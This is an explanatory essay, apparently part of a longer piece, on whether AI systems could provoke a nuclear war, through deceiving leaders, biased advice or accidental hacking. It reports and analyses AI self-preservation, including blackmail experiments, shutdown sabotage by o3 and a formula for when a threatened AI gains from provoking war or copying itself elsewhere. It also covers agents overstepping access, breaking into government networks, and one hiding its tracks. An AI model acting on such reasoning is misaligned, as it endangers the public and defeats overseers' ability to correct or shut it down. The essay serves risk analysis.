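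A cyberattack would have to do much more than either of these to provoke a military response. Governments have put up with a great deal of foreign hacking, and stolen data doesn't reduce a country's ability to strike back later. An attack that seemed to threaten nuclear forces would be far more alarming, but it would come close to touching a launch system. Some players in the hacking war game responded to such a threat by becoming more cautious.

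### A hundred attempts

An AI could also simply keep trying. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 separate actions from the attack on it, most of which failed.

Suppose that each attempt at a provocation has a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to a nuclear war. This is an invented figure, but it is roughly what the five links would give if each held one time in four (0.25⁵). If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

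1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5 per cent.

Real attempts would affect one another. When a government exposes a fake, its officials become more suspicious of the next one, and other governments learn from the case. Pakistan tightened its telephone procedures after the 2008 hoax. The table compares the assumption that attempts are independent with the assumption that each failure makes the next attempt 5 per cent less likely to succeed than the one before.

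| Number of attempts | Independent | Each failure lowers the next chance by 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| 100 | 9.5 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 1,000 | 63 per cent | 2 per cent |

In the last column, almost all the danger comes from the first few dozen attempts. Deceiving governments differs in this way from breaking into computers, because officials may become suspicious after one failed attempt, while a server won't respond differently after a thousand unless somebody has set it up to do so.

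Exposure may also end the attempts. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert, and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack. An AI that its developer can still switch off may therefore get only a few tries if someone traces them.

Failures could also make later attempts more likely to succeed. If B's leaders never discover that an incident was staged, they may go on blaming C and be readier to believe the next one. Besides protecting the catalyst from punishment, slow attribution would therefore leave the false blame in place while relations got worse. If each failure raised the next attempt's chance of success by 1 per cent instead, the total chance over 100 attempts would be about 16 per cent.

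Attempts made in the same period would also share the same conditions. A hundred provocations in a calm month might all fail because neither government was anywhere near war. Nearly all of the risk may fall in a few days of crisis, which the average chance per attempt doesn't show.

In this calculation, success also depends heavily on the last two links, B retaliating and one side using a nuclear weapon. If AI doubled the chance of each of the first three links, from one in four to one in two, an attempt's chance of success would rise eightfold, to about 0.8 per cent. Even if AI made those three links certain, the chance would be only about 6 per cent. One in four is also a very high estimate for the final link, because no conflict between nuclear-armed states has ever led to the use of a nuclear weapon.

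## Do AI advisers make leaders more likely to fall for a provocation?

The officials a provocation is meant to deceive may be using AI themselves. During the 2026 war against Iran, the American military reportedly used a system called Maven to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American corps had earlier used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had required more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Ukraine and Israel have also used AI to sort battlefield data and suggest targets.

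Choosing targets is very different from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. But if governments use similar tools to sort warnings and draft options during a crisis, a model may process a false report before any person reads it, and leaders may see only the model's summary.

An AI adviser could mislead leaders by misreading genuine information, which might start a war without any third party. It could also mislead them by accurately summarising faked information. Or it could leave out doubts or favour harsher options, because of its training or because it is misaligned. In James Johnson's deepfake scenario for the Modern War Institute, hackers leak a video into the target's AI-assisted intelligence system. Johnson doesn't explain why neither the system nor its analysts catch the fake, and researchers have hardly begun to test whether they would catch one.

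### Models in command

Most studies test how models behave in a crisis, not whether they can detect deception. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The models could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

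Every model escalated at first. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear strikes in about 7 per cent of its actions. The finished GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose them, and the other two models chose them in at most about 0.2 per cent of their actions.

Some games began calmly, and others began just after a cyberattack or an invasion. The cyberattack made little consistent difference. GPT-4's average escalation score was 9.8 after a calm start and 11.8 after a cyberattack, while GPT-3.5's was 20.9 after a calm start and 17.8 after a cyberattack. With ten games in each group, these gaps could easily be due to chance. The models seem to have escalated whether or not anyone had provoked them, but all five are now long out of date.

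In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise an American president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. They also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams. Halfway through the exercise, an American AI weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia, and the teams had to plan for China's reaction. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

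Some of the differences were worrying. The president had told the teams to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid an escalating crisis, in that order. Including these priorities in the instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described the simulated advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. The advisers also hardly argued with one another, which matters because a sceptical colleague is one of a leader's better defences against a faked provocation.

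In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play 21 games against each other as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. On each turn, each side announced what it intended to do and chose what it would really do, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games.

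| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening all-out nuclear war | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because a rule of the game replaced its choice with a more violent one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

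GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A false warning of incoming missiles also creates a deadline, so a model that is cautious in ordinary tests might give much more dangerous advice during a false alarm. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

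### A game with unexplained attacks

None of these games has a hidden outsider who stages an attack. The military simulation in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) includes four third-party states among its six nations, but it models their behaviour on research into how outside states balance against others. No published study seems to have tested whether a model would recognise a false-flag attack.

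The closest substitute is the rule that pushed GPT-5.2 into all-out war. On any turn, there was a small chance that the game would replace a player's action with a more violent one. Only that player knew it was an accident, so the rival had to guess the intention behind the action. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

The rival was therefore in much the same position as B's leaders after the explosion in the port, facing a hostile act that the other side's leaders had not ordered. The player who had the accident was in C's position, innocent but without an easy way to prove it. In Herman Kahn's submarine example, Washington needed to explain an accident to Moscow in time. Some of the models instead looked for ways to exploit the confusion. GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might think it unpredictable because of its accident. Claude considered using an accident as cover for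 deliberate nuclear posturing, and Gemini planned to use its new reputation for recklessness to hold captured territory.

An adviser that recommended this to C's leaders would make a catalytic war more likely, because C's best hope is to convince B quickly that it did nothing. But Payne quotes only examples, which don't show how often the models reasoned this way. The models were also trying to win a game. A government that feared a nuclear attack would have more reason to clear up a misunderstanding, and it could use channels the game didn't provide.

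An accident is also easier to attribute than a false flag. In the game, the violent action came from the player who got the blame, so the rival only had to work out whether that player intended it. The game therefore provides no evidence about the third link, in which the victim blames its rival for something the catalyst did.

### Models as advisers

The models in these games acted as leaders or whole teams. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an adviser by having eight models recommend a course of action to a real country in an invented situation. The researchers varied the country and wording in 151 situations, half of them about escalation, to produce 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

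In the escalation questions, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but they recommended either using them or threatening to use them in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. No human experts answered the same questions, so nobody knows whether officials would have been more cautious.

These results look much milder than Payne's, partly because his models made many decisions per game. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. The highest rate of nuclear use for any model in the advice study was 1.9 per cent. If each decision in Payne's games had that chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.981³¹), which is less than half of his 95 per cent. Much of the remaining gap may come from the design of his games, which gave the models a rival to beat and told some of them that their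 opportunity might not come again.

Jensen and colleagues also tested whether alarming language changed the advice, by adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. When that strike was strategic, the added language raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about 4 points for two others. The other five showed no significant change. This is mildly reassuring, since a catalyst would want a situation to look like a threat to survival. But nothing in the questions suggested that the information might be false, and the models could not choose to ask for more information, which is the advice a leader would most need after a staged attack.

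The same model often gave different answers to the same question. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An official who wanted a war could keep asking until the model recommended a nuclear option. If it did so 15 per cent of the time, asking five times would give a 56 per cent chance of at least one nuclear recommendation (1 − 0.85⁵).

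A model's advice can depend on how a question is worded. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that, for most of the models it tested, rewording a question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than asking the same question again. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Users may be able to exploit this sensitivity to limit escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes by the user reduced it.

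The country receiving the advice mattered more than the alarming sentences. The models recommended nuclear options to North Korea 31 per cent of the time and to the United States about 10 per cent. This may partly reflect those countries' real policies, so it isn't necessarily a bias. A catalyst would benefit more from a bias about who is to blame. In another study that Jensen and colleagues cite, based on UN Security Council records, models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. A model with that tendency might be too quick to blame Moscow for an ambiguous attack, although the study wasn't about attribution.

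### Do people follow bad advice?

An adviser's mistakes matter only if people act on them. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies, has already led to deaths in war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents with the American Patriot air-defence system that caused three deaths in 2003. The system's automated tracking and identification had failed, and the organisation operating it was used to leaving it on its automatic settings.

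Researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A minister who has used a chatbot but doesn't know how it fails could easily belong to the middle group.

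In May 2025, Lauren Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the others 18.2 per cent, after allowing for differences such as scores in practice rounds. Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't prove it, and the public had answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI familiar.

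The cadets also seemed to ignore correct advice about as often as the public did, in roughly 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably misleading, because it may include many people who were already right and had no reason to switch. According to the paper, it covers only cases where the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the paper's totals are close to the number of all the easier trials with AI advice.

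Ignoring a computer's correct assessment can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Lauren Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected it.

The cadets were young and had only seconds to study a picture, whereas a president has experienced advisers and usually more time. But the cadets could check the AI's answer against a guide to the aircraft's wings and tail. A president who reads that a rival is preparing to attack has no such guide and depends on other people to check the claim.

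The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. Trusting a tested adviser is usually sensible, but it would help a catalyst. Testing shows how well a system handles the kinds of information its testers thought of, which may not include a new kind of fake. A system that had been right for years could therefore be the most persuasive source of a false report.

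### Human control of the launch decision

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and included no way to check that either side complied. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having made some such commitment.

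The commitment is useful because it rules out a machine launching missiles on a false alarm by itself. But it doesn't cover the information that humans use to make the decision. In Johnson's fictional "flash war" over Taiwan, deepfakes and false flags inflame the crisis, and the American AI adviser recommends a limited nuclear strike only 85 minutes after it begins. Human leaders still authorise every attack, so both governments could say that they had kept humans in control.

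AI advisers could also make leaders harder to deceive. A system that compares a report with thousands of others in seconds might detect that a video is old or that no other evidence supports the report. It would also give people more time to check, unless they used that time to strike sooner.

A second AI system adds less protection than it seems to if both use the same source. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system reports preparations for an attack in 90 per cent of cases when they are real and 5 per cent when they aren't. In a crisis where leaders put the chance of an attack at 1 in 50, one such report would raise it to 27 per cent, and two independent reports would raise it to 87 per cent. But if both systems had analysed the same faked video, the chance would stay at about 27 per cent after the second report. Leaders who didn't know the reports shared a source would put it at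 87 per cent which, on the earlier figures, is above the threshold for striking first even if their forces could survive an attack.

To avoid this mistake, officials need to be able to trace each claim in a summary to its original source. In Johnson's story, they couldn't do this even after the war because neither military had kept the necessary records.

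## Would a misaligned AI have a reason to start a nuclear war?

Kahn's first objection to catalytic war was that the third party would risk too much. The same objection applies to a misaligned AI, which needs electricity, computer chips and people to maintain its equipment, and could lose all of them in a nuclear war. An AI's "reason" or "motive" here means only that a war would serve its aims, whether or not it feels anything.

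### What an AI needs to keep running

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, published an essay arguing that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself too. People run the power stations and replace the many parts of the grid that break. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years. Each step in making new ones depends on a few companies, and much of the knowledge is held only by engineers who learned it on the job.

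A large nuclear war would damage the data centres and power supplies that an AI needs to run. The world's biggest cluster of data centres is in northern Virginia, close to the Pentagon. Data centres far from any target could still lose power, partly because a nuclear explosion at very high altitude creates an electromagnetic pulse that can send damaging currents through power lines. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace even in peacetime, while a data centre's backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most.

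Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which a war between the United States and China could devastate. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. A nuclear war would kill many of the people who run and repair this equipment, and the survivors would have more urgent things to do.

The AI might not stop working at once. One copy of a large model needs only a tiny fraction of a data centre's chips, so it could perhaps run for years on a few surviving machines with their own power supply. But it would have lost most of its computing power and nearly everyone who could do things for it.

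Before starting a war, an AI could learn to run power stations and chip factories without people. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need to practise, and that humans would notice it running a chip factory more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. One reader objected that the essay overstates the difficulties because it never tries to solve them as the AI would. The objection is fair, since an AI could, for instance, arrange for a stockpile of spare chips.

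*Lessons from the Cold War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this dependence to mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can destroy the other and survive. Nobody would have to retaliate, because the AI would eventually stop working without people. The post warns that this protection would weaken if AI controlled the infrastructure and had robots to maintain it. It suggests building data centres that can't operate without human help. Kahn's objection is therefore strong for now but could become much weaker.

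The risk to the AI also depends on which states fight. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would leave most of the world's data centres standing. But it would also spare most of the people who could shut the AI down, because the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. A war that killed those people would probably destroy much of what the AI needs.

### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

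Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. In their model, burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight for years, causing a nuclear winter in which harvests fail around the world.

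*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) explains that researchers largely agree on what a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would do, but disagree about how much would get there. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. University researchers replied that the simulation had assumed too little fuel for the fires.

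Ross blames the split partly on the weapons laboratories' institutional interests, because they benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy. He may be right about those interests, but that doesn't settle how high the soot would rise.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not give a death toll and largely avoided taking sides. It found that the greatest uncertainties concerned the fires and their smoke, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. It noted that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer matches the world's arsenals. It proposed that researchers model four cases, from a single explosion to a war with 2,000 warheads. Its remit excluded radioactive fallout. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

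The dispute matters less for an AI than for people, because an AI doesn't need food. The National Academies also warned that damage to supply chains, finance and communications could spread far beyond the places attacked. This could cut off the supply of chips even if the soot never reached the stratosphere.

### RAND's study of human extinction

In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tested it against nuclear war, engineered diseases and gases that heat the planet.

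Vermeer describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He writes that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Humans are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The team found extinction through disease or heat-trapping gases more plausible, but still very hard to achieve.

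The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes a RAND study that considered three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might take control without permission, or it might deceive the people in charge. The third is very close to what a catalyst would do, since the AI could send messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, or manipulate technical data.

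RAND found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. That finding is only about extinction, so it doesn't rule out an AI deceiving leaders into a war that killed billions. RAND also acknowledged that nuclear weapons would be more dangerous combined with a disease, and that a much smaller population might not survive the next disaster.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without humans. An AI that only wanted to escape human control could do without some of these. It would have to stop its developer's staff and a fairly small number of officials from shutting it down, and most of humanity could survive that.

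Nuclear war would be an unreliable way for an AI to avoid being shut down, because the officials most able to order a shutdown are among those most likely to have bunkers. Governments also tend to take more control of communications in wartime. Britain cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables within hours of entering the First World War in August 1914, and a government today could disconnect networks or seize data centres for its own use.

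### What could an AI gain from a war?

The case for a motive rests mainly on general arguments about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that an AI with almost any final aim would have reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve that aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects a superintelligent AI to see people as a threat, partly because they could build a rival AI.

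In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with such an AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Deaths like that would leave power stations and chip factories undamaged, but a nuclear war would not. So even an AI that wanted everyone dead would have reason to prefer some other method.

A less extreme motive would be to distract governments that were about to restrict or shut down the AI. But a serious crisis short of nuclear war would also do that, without destroying any data centres, and might make governments reluctant to switch off a system their armed forces relied on. An AI that provoked such a crisis could still misjudge how far it would escalate, as human leaders have done, and cause a nuclear war it did not want.

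Another motive would be to stop a rival AI project. Using nuclear weapons for this would be excessive, since sabotage could be enough. *Lessons from the Cold War* discusses a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed that states deter one another from seeking sole dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. If states adopted this policy, an AI might only need to convince one government that a rival project was getting too far ahead.

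An AI could also gain control by being useful. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described in 2019 how people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. Nobody would need to die, and the AI would keep its chips and its technicians. But this process would be too slow to help an AI that expected to be shut down soon.

Survivors of a nuclear war might also turn against AI. Readers discussed a similar idea in the comments on Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, posted in 2024. One thought that a recovering civilisation would fear dangerous technologies and try hard to avoid another disaster. Another found this plausible after something like an accident but less so after a nuclear war, which people might blame on their enemies. An AI that had secretly provoked the war would benefit if survivors blamed one another. If they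 found out what it had done, they would have strong reason to destroy whatever was left of it.

### An ambitious AI or a desperate one?

Kahn distinguished between an ambitious third power, which hoped to gain from a war, and a desperate one, which saw no other way out. An ambitious AI would usually do better to wait. As people rely on AI more and robots improve, it would become less dependent on humans and harder to shut down. A desperate AI, one that expected people to shut it down soon, would have less to lose.

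Some simple arithmetic shows how desperate it would have to be. Suppose that an AI cares only about staying in operation, and has a chance k of doing so if it provokes nobody. If it tries to provoke a nuclear war, the attempt succeeds with chance c, and it then survives the war with chance w. If the attempt fails, people trace it and shut it down with chance d. Otherwise its prospects are the same as before. Its overall chance of staying in operation is then

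c × w + (1 − c) × (1 − d) × k,

which is better than k only when

k < c × w / (c + d − c × d).

Let w and d both be 10 per cent. If an attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance (c) of causing a nuclear war, as in the earlier example of repeated attempts, the AI improves its chances only if k is below about 0.1 per cent. In a severe crisis, c might be 10 per cent, and the limit on k would rise to about 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but the limit can never be higher than w, so an AI that is more likely to survive peace than nuclear war can't improve its chances by provoking one.

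Even a desperate AI would probably have better options than provoking a war. A 1 per cent chance of copying itself to a computer its developer didn't control would give it about 100 times the chance of survival it would get from a provocation with a 0.1 per cent chance of success. Desperate states have mostly looked for a rescuer, and an AI could do the same by offering its services to a rival company or government.

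The formula doesn't cover an AI that would accept its own destruction. AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would normally want to survive to pursue them, while one without such goals would have less reason to seek power. It also notes that some people commit murder-suicide, so an intelligent being can choose to destroy itself along with others.

### Evidence from model behaviour

Experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025 gave some support to the idea of a desperate AI. Models handled email for an invented company, and the emails showed that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, and said it knew of no such case in real use.

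Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Some of this resistance may have come from confusion about which instruction to follow rather than from self-preservation. Two Google DeepMind researchers found that models complied once the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task.

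These results suggest that the threat of shutdown can lead some models to act harmfully. But blackmailing one man poses little risk to a model, whereas a nuclear war could destroy the machines it runs on. Models readily used nuclear weapons in Payne's 2026 war games, but they were playing national leaders and had nothing of their own at stake, so the games don't show whether a model threatened with shutdown would take that risk.

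The agents in the real incidents of 2026 were working on their assigned tasks, and there is no sign that any of them was trying to avoid shutdown, so they fit neither of Kahn's types.

### An agent that never meant to start a war

Suppose a company in C asks an AI agent to study shipping routes, and the agent breaks into a naval network in B to get better data. B's investigators correctly trace the break-in to C. B's leaders conclude that C's government is preparing an attack, and they strike first.

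If this became a nuclear war, it would be closer to what Kahn called an accident. It would not be catalytic in the strict sense, because nobody deliberately provoked it. B's leaders would still face the same problem as after a staged provocation, since they could see the break-in but not the reason for it.

Kahn's objection about risk does not apply here, because the agent never considers whether a war would harm it. A milder version of the first step has already happened, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal. Ordinary tasks may also produce many more break-ins than any plot would. If accidental break-ins were 100 times as common as deliberate provocations, and each was a hundredth as likely to lead to war, the two would be equally dangerous overall.

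Competition over AI could make the false blame more believable. AI Frontiers argues that leaders fear falling behind in AI permanently, and that many people believe AI favours whoever strikes first. If governments also expect rivals to sabotage their AI projects, an agent that accidentally damaged a project would seem to confirm that fear.

An accidental incident might also be less dangerous than a deliberate one. The agent would not choose the worst moment of a crisis or plant evidence against C, and it would have no reason to try again after finishing its task. Its developer would usually have records that could help clear C's government. However, the agent in AISI's test covered its tracks, so an agent that was not trying to start a war might still hide evidence that investigators needed.

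Few governments have responded to hacking with force, so most such incidents would probably end in a diplomatic complaint. This danger is nearer mainly because it requires so little of the AI. A developer that looked only for hostile aims could miss it, since the agent in B's network would have been trying to finish a report on shipping.
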